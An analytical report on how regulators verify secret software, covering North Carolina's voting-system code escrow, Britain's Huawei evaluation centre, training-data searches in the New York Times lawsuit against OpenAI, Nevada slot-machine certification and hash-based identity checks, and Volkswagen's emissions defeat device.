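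North Carolina adopted escrow for elections after Carteret County lost more than 4,400 electronic ballots in November 2004. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems*, first passed in 2005, requires a vendor to deposit the source code, the built program, the scripts and libraries for building it, instructions for compiling it, and a list of the programmers. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the software in the state's machines and ensure that it continues to match. A wilful breach is a felony and also carries a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. Putting new source code into a working system without notice is a separate felony.

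An oath gives the chief executive a strong reason to be careful, but a mistake or a lie could still go undetected. The law does require a vendor to deposit everything someone else would need to build the program and compare it with the one installed on a machine.

Source code in ordinary escrow stays sealed until a release event, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems* also allows review of the escrowed code while the vendor is still in business by four groups: the State Board of Elections, the state's information-technology department, the county that buys the machines and the chairs of the recognised political parties. Each may appoint up to three people, none of them a competitor of the vendor. Including the parties is a good idea, since each has reason to look for a fault that could help the other. The State Board, or an independent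 expert it chooses, must also review the code before certifying a system. If the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to maintain the software, the escrow agent gives the source code to the county, which may use it for the rest of the contract.

Diebold Election Systems, whose machines about 20 counties already used, sued in November 2005 to avoid these requirements, and a court granted it a temporary order protecting it from them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, then joined the case on behalf of a local campaigner. EFF's *E-Voting Company Forced to Comply with Election Transparency Laws* recounts that the judge dismissed Diebold's suit. The State Board certified Diebold anyway. EFF sued the board and lost, but Diebold still had not deposited its code, and according to EFF the company withdrew just before Christmas.

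Robertson (2005), in *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*, reports that Diebold withdrew partly because its machines contained software owned by others, such as Microsoft, which it had no permission to deposit. The company feared a felony charge if it left anything out, and its lawyer did not believe any vendor could comply with the letter of the law. Sequoia, another certified vendor, had pulled out earlier in December. That left Election Systems & Software, which promised to comply, as the only cleared supplier when roughly 90 of the state's 100 counties needed new or upgraded equipment.

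The board had tried to resolve the problem of software from other companies, such as Microsoft. eWeek's *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors* reports that vendors would only have to tell the board where those companies had put their own code in escrow. This was a reasonable compromise, but the statute covered "all software" relevant to the system, so a cautious lawyer might still have worried about prosecution. The state kept its escrow law, but for a time it could buy from only one company.

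### Reading code in a clean room

Companies that sue each other over software have a similar problem, because each side's experts need to read the other's code. The judge usually sets the terms in a protective order. The owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection in a locked room, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's outside lawyers and experts may read it there during business hours, but its engineers generally may not. The owner learns the experts' names beforehand and can object to them. Someone logs every visit. Readers may take notes but not copy code into them, and they can ask for printouts of limited passages to use in court.

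North Carolina's rule for reading escrowed voting software is stricter. The State Board of Elections' *Authorized Access to Voting System Information in Escrow* took effect in February 2024, more than 18 years after the escrow law. Staff at the North Carolina Office of Administrative Hearings (2022) had recommended an objection to an earlier version because it was unclear and the board lacked the authority for it.

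Under the 2024 rule, readers must be US citizens, pass a criminal record check, submit a résumé and swear that they have never leaked confidential information. The vendor supplies up to three computers with analysis tools installed and tamper-evident seals over the ports. Readers may not bring in a phone, camera or smart watch. They have read-only access for at most ten business days, and never between the start of early voting and the final count. Up to three of the vendor's representatives may watch throughout. Readers give the State Board copies of their notes.

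Most of these terms protect the code without much hindering the readers. The time limit is more damaging, since three people get at most 30 working days between them to understand a complete voting system. They may report a flaw to the State Board, the vendor, other authorised readers, federal election-security staff or a court under seal, but not to the public. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret makes sense because an attacker could use it, but the rule sets no date after which readers may speak publicly. Voters may therefore never learn of a flaw if the vendor and the board do nothing about it.

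### The Huawei centre in Banbury

British telephone companies began to buy network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, in the 2000s. Officials worried that the equipment might contain hidden weaknesses that the Chinese state could exploit. In November 2010, by agreement with the government, Huawei opened a clean room in Banbury, Oxfordshire, called the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where a permanent staff of specialists read the company's source code and tested its products.

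Huawei owned and funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), but its staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their applications. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, typically for six months. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) counts 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year they completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of whole network designs. The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. British security teams and Huawei's headquarters both approved the centre's new building, and headquarters allowed it to hold all of the company's source code.

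From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telephone companies. Every year, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

Huawei owned the laboratory that inspected its products, but independence does not seem to have been the main difficulty. The 2018 audit produced one finding, of low priority. The board's members, including Huawei's executive, unanimously agreed on reports that were very damaging to Huawei, and published them without a confidential annex. However, the HCSEC Oversight Board later complained in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed.

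The larger problem was that nobody could show that the code in Banbury matched the code in the network. The NCSC wanted Huawei to make its builds repeatable so that the Banbury centre could compare its own build of each product with the file installed in British networks. Gambling regulators make the same kind of identity check on slot machines. IT Pro's *UK gov* reports that in 2018 Huawei had still not integrated the necessary changes into its wider development process.

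In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 it gave only "limited assurance", partly because of the missing match. Another reason, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, was that Huawei did not properly control other suppliers' software components, some of which would soon lose long-term support. In 2019 the board reported further serious defects in Huawei's engineering and no material progress on the earlier ones. By the 2021 report Huawei had made progress on matching the files, but the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality during 2020.

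Reading the source code was still useful despite the mismatch. If the staff found careless programming, the installed product probably had the same fault, since a company has no reason to show inspectors worse code than it sells. But finding no hidden weakness was only weak evidence about the installed equipment, which might be running different code. Reading code in a clean room without checking that it matches the installed code is therefore much better for finding incompetence than for ruling out sabotage, the government's original concern.

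In July 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions that cut Huawei off from its usual chips, rather than anything the centre had found in Huawei's code. The centre continued its work in Banbury, but City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had stopped publishing the board's reports after 2021.

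### Searching OpenAI's training data

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to train AI models. To prove copying, the newspaper needed to know which of its articles were in the training data. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes what followed.

OpenAI set up two virtual machines (portions of a larger computer that behave like separate computers) so that lawyers for The Times and the Daily News could search its training sets for their clients' work. In November 2024 the newspapers reported that their programs and search results on one machine had disappeared. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. The newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on the search, and they could not use the data they recovered to show where OpenAI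 had used their articles.

The loss may have been accidental. But the readers had stored their work on a computer that their opponent controlled, so they could neither prevent the loss nor prove who had caused it. North Carolina's rule is better here because a neutral body holds copies of the readers' notes. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that runs programs on data the machine's operator cannot read. It could have kept the searches hidden from OpenAI, but it would not have stopped anyone from deleting the results.

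The newspapers then argued that OpenAI was best placed to do the searching, and asked it to admit or deny, for each article, that it had used it. OpenAI objected that this came to nearly 500 million requests. The parties ended up with a narrower method: OpenAI searches its own data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles.

This search will miss some copies. A website may have republished an article under another address, and a paraphrase or a very short excerpt may not contain any of the six-word sequences. The newspapers now also depend on OpenAI to run the search properly, but they no longer have to navigate an enormous dataset that OpenAI's staff know far better.

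### Substituting one kind of access for another

In effect, the newspapers gave up direct access to the data in exchange for answers from the company. Cen and colleagues want judges to consider such exchanges systematically. They list seven things that an AI company has and its opponent usually lacks: the model, the data, internal documents, usage logs, expertise, computing power, and software for running tests. More of one can often make up for less of another. A company that will not release its source code might offer design documents, internal test results and supervised testing. One that wants to keep its documents private might give generous access to the model, data and logs, which may support many of the same conclusions.

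One proposed test has three steps. The judge first asks whether more access would make a difference. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

The judge then compares the access requested with the minimum needed to reproduce the alleged wrong. "Benefit" is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access by other means. "Risk" is the company's expected loss, taking into account how likely a leak is. The request passes if

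benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

Suppose a newspaper asks for a full copy of a training set that would cost it $50 million to assemble. If there is a 10 percent chance of a leak that would cost the developer $100 million, the risk is $10 million and the ratio of value to risk is 5. Suppose the minimum is a supervised search for the newspaper's own articles, worth $4 million to the newspaper by the same measure, at a risk of $200,000. The search has a ratio of 20, which is higher than the full copy's, so the judge refuses the full copy. The newspaper can still ask for the search, which passes automatically.

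In the last step, the company may propose a substitute, such as a clean room or a different mix of materials. The substitute must be just as useful for proving the claim and must not lower the ratio. Instead of giving any access, the company can let the court assume that the missing evidence would have gone against it.

The second step is less exact than it looks. An outsider can hardly estimate the cost of assembling a dataset whose contents are secret, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate its own risk. "Benefit" also measures how expensive the access would be to replace rather than how much it would prove. The third step is more practical, because it requires a company that objects to one kind of access to offer another that works.

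Substitutes for source code can also leave out the important fact, as two American criminal cases in the same paper show. Both concerned TrueAllele, a secret program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California court refused a defendant the source code, partly because published descriptions and validation studies were available. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies before the court. It also had the example of FST, a similar program whose source code independent experts had read. They found that FST left out some of the less informative DNA data. Nobody could have learnt of this omission from the documentation, and it turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

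Judges have one advantage over regulators in choosing a substitute for source code, because a lawsuit contains a specific claim. A judge can ask whether design documents or a supervised test would settle that claim. A regulator who inspects a product before anyone has complained often does not know what to look for, and cannot easily tell whether the material a company offers in place of its code omits something important.

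## Gambling machines: licensed laboratories and checks on installed software

A slot machine is easier to inspect than most secret software, because the regulator knows beforehand that the program should produce random results at stated odds and pay the winners. Nevada's regulators approve each program before a casino may use it, and their agents can later check whether the casino is still running the approved version.

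The Nevada Gaming Control Board investigates companies, examines machines and enforces the rules. The Nevada Gaming Commission adopts the regulations and decides the cases the Board refers to it. Both revised their rules on machines in February 2026.

### From the licence to the casino floor

Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), only a licensed manufacturer may apply to have a machine approved. The state handles a manufacturer's licence application as it handles a large casino's. Outside programmers who write code for the manufacturer do not need a licence, but the Commission can investigate any of them. If it finds one unsuitable, every licensed manufacturer must stop working with that person, and machines containing their code may lose approval. Manufacturers therefore have to keep a record of which contractor wrote which code.

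Before a manufacturer applies to the Nevada Gaming Control Board for approval of a new gambling machine, it pays a private laboratory to certify that the machine complies with Nevada's rules. It then sends the Board drawings, pictures of the screens, a report addressing each relevant standard, and a description of the machine in both technical and ordinary language. It also names someone who understands the machine and will answer the Board's questions. On the Board's *New Gaming Device Approval Request Form* (2026), a company official declares under penalty of perjury that the description is complete and accurate.

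The submission includes the payout mathematics, because a machine must in theory return at least 75 percent of the money wagered on every bet it offers. Suppose a simple machine has three reels with 20 positions each, and each reel has one seven, four bells and 15 blanks. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 equally likely results. One of them is three sevens, which pays 2,000 coins, and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them are three bells, which pay 75 coins. On a one-coin bet, the machine returns

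(1 × 2,000 + 64 × 75) / 8,000 = 0.85

or 85 percent of what players put in.

The manufacturer used to send the Board its programs as well. The October 2025 version of the form, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *New Gaming Device Approval Request Form* (2025), required copies of all source code and executable software. The Board's *Updated Submission Standards and Forms* (2026), a notice dated 5 March, dropped both requirements without giving a reason, though the laboratories still have to read the source code. The change leaves the Board with fewer secrets to protect, but an official who doubts a laboratory's certificate must now ask for the program before investigating. The Board can still demand anything else it needs to evaluate a machine. It can also require two working models, take them apart and destroy components in the process.

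The manufacturer pays for all of this. The official charges below come from the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026).

| Item | Charge |
|---|---|
| Deposit for a new machine | At least $13,000 |
| Review of a new machine | $200 an hour |
| Review of a change to an approved machine | $1,800 per component for the first four hours, then $200 an hour |
| Laboratory certification | Whatever the manufacturer and the laboratory agree |

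The minimum deposit covers 65 hours of the Board's time. If the money runs out, the Board stops work.

The Board's chair may next require a field test, in which a casino offers the machine to the public for up to 180 days, with a possible extension of 90. The manufacturer may not change the machine during the test without permission, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it. A manufacturer can skip the test if it shows that another state or country with materially the same standards has approved the machine, and that a casino there has offered at least ten of them to the public for 30 days or more in compliance with its rules. An experimental route called New Innovation Beta allows a field test before a laboratory has certified the machine, but the casino must then tell players that the product is not final.

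Before the decision, the Board's own laboratory writes an explanation of how the machine works and sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 15 business days to correct the explanation and certify, again under penalty of perjury, that it is right to the best of its knowledge. This step is useful because a manufacturer that sees that officials have misunderstood its machine would risk a perjury charge by staying silent. Drug review has no equivalent step. The chair can later revoke the approval of any machine that does not work as the manufacturer certified.

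The chair usually approves a new machine alone, but may refer it to the full Board and the Commission. If a manufacturer learns that an approved machine no longer complies, it has three business days to report this.

Changes go through a shorter version of the same process. The manufacturer needs a new certificate and prior approval for any change to a "control program", the software that determines wins and losses, keeps the accounts or verifies other software. It can change artwork freely unless players need the artwork to understand the game. If somebody has found a way to cheat a machine, the chair can approve a repair orally, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to send the repair to a laboratory.

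The rule for online gambling systems is looser. A manufacturer may install certain updates, such as a database improvement, as soon as it has notified the Board, and has 180 days to submit them with a laboratory's certificate. This exception is for changes with no regulatory effect, but during those 180 days the manufacturer is the main judge of whether a change has a regulatory effect.

### What the laboratory reads, and who pays it

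An independent testing laboratory is a private company that the Board has registered to inspect and certify gambling products. Its main advantage over a player, or an official with a sample machine, is that it can read the source code. For example, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs*, a standard from Ontario's gambling regulator, prohibits any code that could interfere with the program's proper operation, including cheats and "Easter eggs", which are hidden features that a programmer added as a joke. The reviewer must not have been directly involved in developing the machine.

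In Nevada, the laboratory must also attest that the source code it read "successfully produced materially identical software to the production software tested". The British reviewers of Huawei's code in Banbury lacked such a match for years. The word "materially" allows for harmless differences, such as when the program was built, but the laboratory must judge which differences are harmless. Its results must also list a hash of every relevant file as it will appear on an installed machine, any problems it found, and how the manufacturer resolved them. The laboratory signs its certification under penalty of perjury.

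The manufacturer chooses the laboratory, negotiates the fee and pays it. Regulation 14 tries to contain this conflict of interest in several ways:

- The laboratory, its staff and its owners may not have a financial interest in any manufacturer, distributor or casino, or take part in designing a gambling product.
- The Board approves the laboratory's test methods before it uses them, reviews its work on site, and has "immediate and unfettered access" to its premises.
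- The laboratory must immediately report any attempt to influence it improperly.
- A tester who has recently left a manufacturer may not certify products that he or she worked on there, for a year after joining the laboratory.
- The laboratory must keep everything it receives confidential and check the backgrounds of the people it hires as testers.

Laboratories may still sell advice to manufacturers, as long as it does not suggest how to design a product. This rule is hard to follow because explaining why a game failed a test comes close to explaining how to fix it.

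*GLI Product Certification Scheme* (2026) describes the safeguards at Gaming Laboratories International, a large testing company. A committee looks for risks to the company's impartiality, but its members are company employees, with some input from people elsewhere in the gambling industry. The Board's power to enter a laboratory and end its registration is probably a stronger deterrent. But none of these rules stops a manufacturer from choosing whichever registered laboratory it finds quickest or least demanding.

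Gaming Laboratories International tests one or more samples of a product. Its scheme does not require it to check the machines the manufacturer makes afterwards, so someone else has to check what software is running in the casinos.

### The identity check

An inspector can have a machine report the hash of its program and then look for that hash on the laboratory's list. This catches an accidental mix-up or a clumsy substitution. But the machine under suspicion calculates the hash, and the correct hash never changes, so whoever installs a rigged program can have it store the approved program's hash and report that at every inspection.

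To prevent this, the inspector can send the machine a new number, called a seed or key, and ask for a hash of the seed and the program together. In a toy example, the approved program is the four numbers 3, 1, 4, 2 and the rigged program is 3, 1, 4, 7. The machine starts with the seed, adds the first number, squares the result and keeps the last two digits. It then repeats these steps with each remaining number, carrying the result forward. With a seed of 0, the approved program gives 09, 00, 16 and 24, and the last value is the hash.

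| Seed | Correct answer | Rigged machine hashes its own program | Rigged machine repeats a stored 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, every time | 24 | 29 (caught) | 24 (passes) |
| 5 | 49 | 04 (caught) | 24 (caught) |
| 8 | 16 | 01 (caught) | 24 (caught) |

A rigged machine could store the answers to all 100 possible two-digit seeds, but a real seed has 64 characters, which gives it more possible values than any memory could hold.

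Real machines often use a standard method called HMAC, which mixes in the key twice:

HMAC = H(K₁ + H(K₂ + program))

H is an ordinary hash, K₁ and K₂ are two versions of the key, and the plus signs mean joining strings end to end. HMAC also compensates for a weakness in SHA-1, the older hash that Nevada still uses. In 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare such a pair, submit the honest program and install the other one. But the two programs would almost certainly produce different HMAC values once an inspector added a key that the manufacturer had not known in advance.

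*Electronic Gaming Device Authentication*, in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, requires machines to support this kind of check using HMAC with SHA-1. A state agent plugs into a port inside the cabinet, without opening the locked compartment that holds the processor. The machine must complete the check within 20 minutes and does not have to restart. Previously an agent might have had to remove the chips to verify them. The rule also requires machines to work with checking tools from other companies that the state has approved.

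Queensland checks installed software daily. The Queensland Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Data Requirements for QCOM3 Machines* (2025) describes files that the regulator sends to the companies that monitor gambling machines in the state. Each file covers up to a month and gives a seed for each date, along with the correct SHA-256 hash of each approved program for that seed. In one example, version 1.01 of a game called Grand Prix Racing should return a hash beginning "fae3" on 31 March 2025, and version 1.02 a hash beginning "c83b". The regulator lists both versions because both are still approved. Both hashes change the next day because the seed is different.

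The monitoring company can therefore check a program every day without having a copy of it. But the lists need protection, because a month of answers for one program is about 2,000 characters, and a thief who got the file early could load them all into a rigged machine.

Using seeds also requires somebody trustworthy to keep the whole approved program and calculate the correct answers, because an inspector who has only the program's plain hash cannot work out the answer for a new seed. Queensland's regulator supplies the answers. Nevada's Board no longer routinely collects programs, so it would presumably have to get the answers from the laboratory or the manufacturer, though those from the manufacturer would be much less useful as a check.

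A machine that stores a complete copy of the approved program alongside a rigged one can pass the check even if the seed is fresh, because it can hash the approved copy and run games on the rigged one. Anyone who wants proof of which AI model a company's servers are running faces the same problem.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a draft from January, would require a machine to search its storage for unintended programs or data and to stop play if it finds any. The machine would also have to verify its programs whenever the power comes on, the game resets or a door opens. These checks work well against an outsider who adds programs or data to a legitimate machine, but less well against a manufacturer that has also rigged the checking software. An inspector who suspects such rigging must remove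 the storage and read it on another computer.

### American Coin's missing jackpots

In the late 1980s American Coin, a Las Vegas company, had video poker machines with code it had not declared to the regulators. The code withheld some of the largest jackpots. If the simple machine described earlier never showed three sevens, its return would fall from 85 to 60 percent, which is below Nevada's present minimum. Players would still see frequent small wins.

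Neither the manufacturer's description, which left out the code, nor tests of how the machine behaved exposed the scheme. A royal flush, the best hand in poker, turns up roughly once in 40,000 hands on an honest machine, but there is a 37 percent chance of seeing none in that many hands. An honest machine would have to deal about 120,000 hands to have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. That is 200 hours of play at ten hands a minute, and a program that withheld only half of the royal flushes would take far longer to catch.

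Someone who reads the source code can find such a cheat much faster, if the company hands over all the code and the machines run that same code. Regulation 14 now requires every possible outcome to be available at the start of each play. It also bars a machine from changing any function based on how much of the players' money it has kept.

Misleading programs are not always hidden from the regulator. In 1989 the Commission considered machines from another manufacturer, Universal, that put certain symbols on the pay line more often than chance would have. The Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* reports that the Commission voted 4 to 1 against the machines after hours of testimony. One of the Board's technical staff argued that a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting the winning symbols. An identity check would not have helped,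 because the dispute was about whether the state should allow the feature at all.

### Ronald Harris and the inspectors' laptops

Ronald Harris worked for years as a technician in the Board's electronics division, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. Agents in the field used laptops to check that slot machines were working correctly, and Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops. The Las Vegas Sun reports that when his colleagues connected the laptops to machines to check them, the program installed a cheat. The machines would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a particular sequence, and Harris's accomplices collected the winnings.

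By late 1994 Harris had found a method that did not require tampering. A computer usually produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting value, so anyone who knows the rule and the computer's current state can calculate the next number. Harris wrote a program that predicted the results of some electronic keno and poker games. In keno, players choose numbers before a draw, as in a lottery. In December he and a partner, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in under five minutes.

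In January 1995 they tried it in Atlantic City and won a $100,000 prize. Police arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid him, and Harris when he landed in Las Vegas. The Board fired Harris within days, according to a chronology in the Las Vegas Sun. He pleaded guilty to four counts of slot cheating in 1996, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. A prosecutor estimated from tax forms that the illegal payouts were at least $42,000, and said nobody knew the full amount. Harris's lawyer said his client had made only $15,000.

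The two schemes call for different remedies. The first worked because the checking equipment could write to the machine as well as read from it, and one employee could alter that equipment unnoticed. A fresh seed protects against a rigged machine only if the inspector is honest. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) now prohibit outside connections from directly reaching the control programs of games that run from a central server. The January draft would also require at least two people to take part whenever anyone gains full control of such a server. Regulators could apply the same precautions to their own laptops.

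No identity check would have caught the keno scheme, because the casinos were running the approved programs and the flaw was in how those programs chose their numbers. Nevada's 2026 standards define a stronger kind of random number generator, which should resist attack even by someone who knows its past or current internal state.

Harris's case also supports the worry about giving officials secret code. He had a legitimate reason to study how the machines worked, and he used what he learnt to steal from the casinos.

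### Eddie Tipton and the predictable draws

Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for a group of American state lotteries. He also built and programmed some of the computers that drew the winning numbers. In December 2010 somebody bought a ticket in Iowa that won $16.5 million. The state refused to pay an anonymous claimant, and its investigation led to Tipton.

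Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) reports that investigators found an altered library, a file of code that other programs use, on a computer that had drawn a winning combination in Wisconsin in 2007. A longtime friend of Tipton and his brother Tommy had collected that prize. According to Security Affairs' *Security director hacked lottery*, the altered library switched the computer on three days of the year to a different number generator, whose results Tipton could predict. *How A Geek Can Win in the Lottery* (2018) adds that the draw also had to fall on a Wednesday or a Saturday after 8 p.m., and it lists wins in Colorado, Kansas and Oklahoma. The scheme is thought to have brought in more than $2.2 million.

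A court sentenced Tipton to ten years in prison in September 2015 for his part in the Iowa fraud. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to further charges and received up to 25 years.

The system had passed certification. Tests of its output would not have exposed him because the computer used its normal generator on almost every day of the year, and on the special dates the numbers would still have looked random in a single draw. To detect the scheme, a tester would have had to set the computer's clock to one of those dates, run the same draw repeatedly and notice that the results were predictable.

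Whether an identity check would have caught Tipton depends on when he altered the file. According to court documents from 2016, someone added the code after an audit of the computer. If so, comparing the software with the certified version just before the draw would have revealed the change. Tipton's defence was that he had only exploited an existing loophole in the generator. In that case the hashes would have matched, and only a careful reading of the code could have exposed the loophole. The court documents are more convincing, because the file on the Wisconsin computer differed from the legitimate one. But the lottery association also audited its systems during the investigation and found nothing suspicious.

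A hash check would have been useless if Tipton, the security chief, had run it himself. An outsider would have had to take the hash and compare it with a list that Tipton could not change. Both Tipton and Harris were caught because of unusually large prizes, after inspections had missed them for years.

### Why manufacturers hand over their code

Manufacturers of gambling machines give their source code to licensed laboratories before they sell a machine, whereas futures traders fought the source-code clause of Regulation AT until the CFTC withdrew the proposal. The most likely reason is that a game program is worth less to a competitor than a trading program. Anyone can copy a game's theme, artwork and bonus rounds by playing it, but a rival who read a trading program could trade against it. Approval also lets the manufacturer sell the machine and gives casinos a reason to trust it, while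 a trader would have gained nothing by disclosing a program already in use.

Manufacturers seem to tolerate review even when it is done by a government that might prosecute them, and not by a private laboratory under contract. As late as the October 2025 form, Nevada's Board required manufacturers to give it all the source code, and they kept applying.

Harris's keno scheme is a better objection, because it shows that knowing how a game works can be extremely valuable to a thief. But casinos, not manufacturers, paid for his winnings. A company can more easily accept the risk of a leak if its customers bear most of the loss, although those customers may well buy from another company next time.

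The power to refuse a licence also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Diebold needed North Carolina's approval, but it left the state rather than deposit its code, and it could still sell voting machines elsewhere. A slot-machine company that left Nevada would lose an important market and could face a similar demand in the next one, since Ontario also requires independent reviews of source code.

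Timing may also explain part of the difference. Gambling companies that could not accept code review have left the industry or never joined it, so those that remain seem willing. The traders were already in business when the government proposed a new demand. Comparing the two cases cannot separate the effect of timing from that of the code's value. Gambling is therefore good evidence that outsiders can routinely read a whole industry's source code, but much weaker evidence that an established industry with more valuable secrets would agree to it.

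## Vehicle emissions: declared software, laboratory tests and defeat devices

Before 2015, car regulators asked for much less than Nevada's gambling regulators do. They measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory and read the maker's description of its emission controls, but did not read the engine software. Between 2009 and 2015, the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise the laboratory test. The cars met the legal limit in the laboratory but exceeded it many times over on the road.

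### Certification before 2015

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA, the federal environmental agency, before it can sell a new model in the United States, and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. The car must first pass a laboratory test. It sits on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds called a driving cycle. The main American city cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. The laboratory measures the pollutants in the exhaust and compares them with a limit. For Volkswagen's diesels, the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Manufacturers run most of these tests themselves, and the EPA repeats some of them.

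Regulators publish the test cycle in advance. As Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* (2017), this allows an independent laboratory to repeat the test fairly. But it also means the manufacturer knows exactly how the car will move during the test.

Second, the manufacturer must submit a written application describing every "auxiliary emission control device", which American law defines as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or anything else in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. Many of these devices are legitimate. For example, an engine may need to recirculate less exhaust in very cold weather to avoid damage. The manufacturer must justify each device, and the EPA generally keeps the descriptions confidential because they would show competitors how the company tunes its engines.

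The EPA then decides whether any declared device is a defeat device, which is one that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. There are exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially includes, devices that protect the vehicle from damage or accidents, starting the engine, and emergency vehicles. The American definition does not require that the device detect a test or that anyone meant to cheat.

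A company representative signed a statement that went with the application. The EPA could question anything in the application, but the application would not reveal a device the company had left out. European law defined defeat devices in much the same words, but did not require car manufacturers to file such a detailed list until 2016.

### What clean exhaust costs

Diesel engines produce more NOx and soot than petrol engines, and most methods of removing the NOx have drawbacks. Contag and colleagues describe three of these methods.

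| Method | How it reduces NOx | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Sends some exhaust back into the engine | More soot, which fills the particulate filter faster |
| NOx trap | Stores NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, after which the engine runs on a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear the trap | Extra fuel and more soot |
| Urea injection | Sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust | A more complicated system, and a tank that somebody has to refill |

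The soot mattered because American rules required Volkswagen's particulate filter to last 120,000 miles. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only about 50,000 miles at normal load.

In a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice for its guilty plea of January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel that both met the new American emissions limit and attracted enough customers. Audi developed the larger 3.0-litre engines, which used urea. Injecting less urea on the road meant that the cars could go longer between services and have a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the boot.

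### How the software recognised the test

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea for the defeat device from Audi. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it in that form for the American project. That November, other engineers objected to a supervisor, who told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

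Contag and colleagues reconstructed the method from the engine controller's software and its technical documents. Bosch, which made the controller, called the relevant signal the "acoustic condition". In a typical version it worked as follows:

1. When the engine started, the controller checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140°C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres. Almost every start met these conditions. The controller then assumed that a test was under way.
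2. It measured the time since the car had first exceeded a set speed, and the distance the car had travelled.
3. For each official cycle in its memory, it looked up the shortest and longest distance that a car following the cycle could have covered by that time. If the real distance was outside this range, it ruled out that cycle for the rest of the trip.
4. Once it had ruled out every cycle, it switched the engine to its road settings, which could change the fuel injection and the amount of recirculated exhaust.

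On the American city test cycle, for instance, a car covers roughly six kilometres in the first ten minutes. A car that has covered 12 kilometres by then on a fast road, or two in heavy traffic, is not being tested.

If the controller classified a real test as ordinary driving, the car would fail the test. The opposite error was less serious, because the car would run cleaner than it needed to for a while. But in 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put stress on the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, each of whom told them to destroy it.

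The engineers solved the problem by having the car start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. They also made the software check the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. In the version that Contag and colleagues examined, the software ruled out some of the test cycles if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second. Volkswagen installed the new function during maintenance on cars already on the road, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

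Customers' cars could run exactly the software that the EPA had certified, so the kind of identity check used on slot machines would not have exposed a defeat device.

### Earlier warnings

In an earlier case, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 to use a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This stopped the engine from stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The official test ran with the air conditioning off, so the cars passed. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

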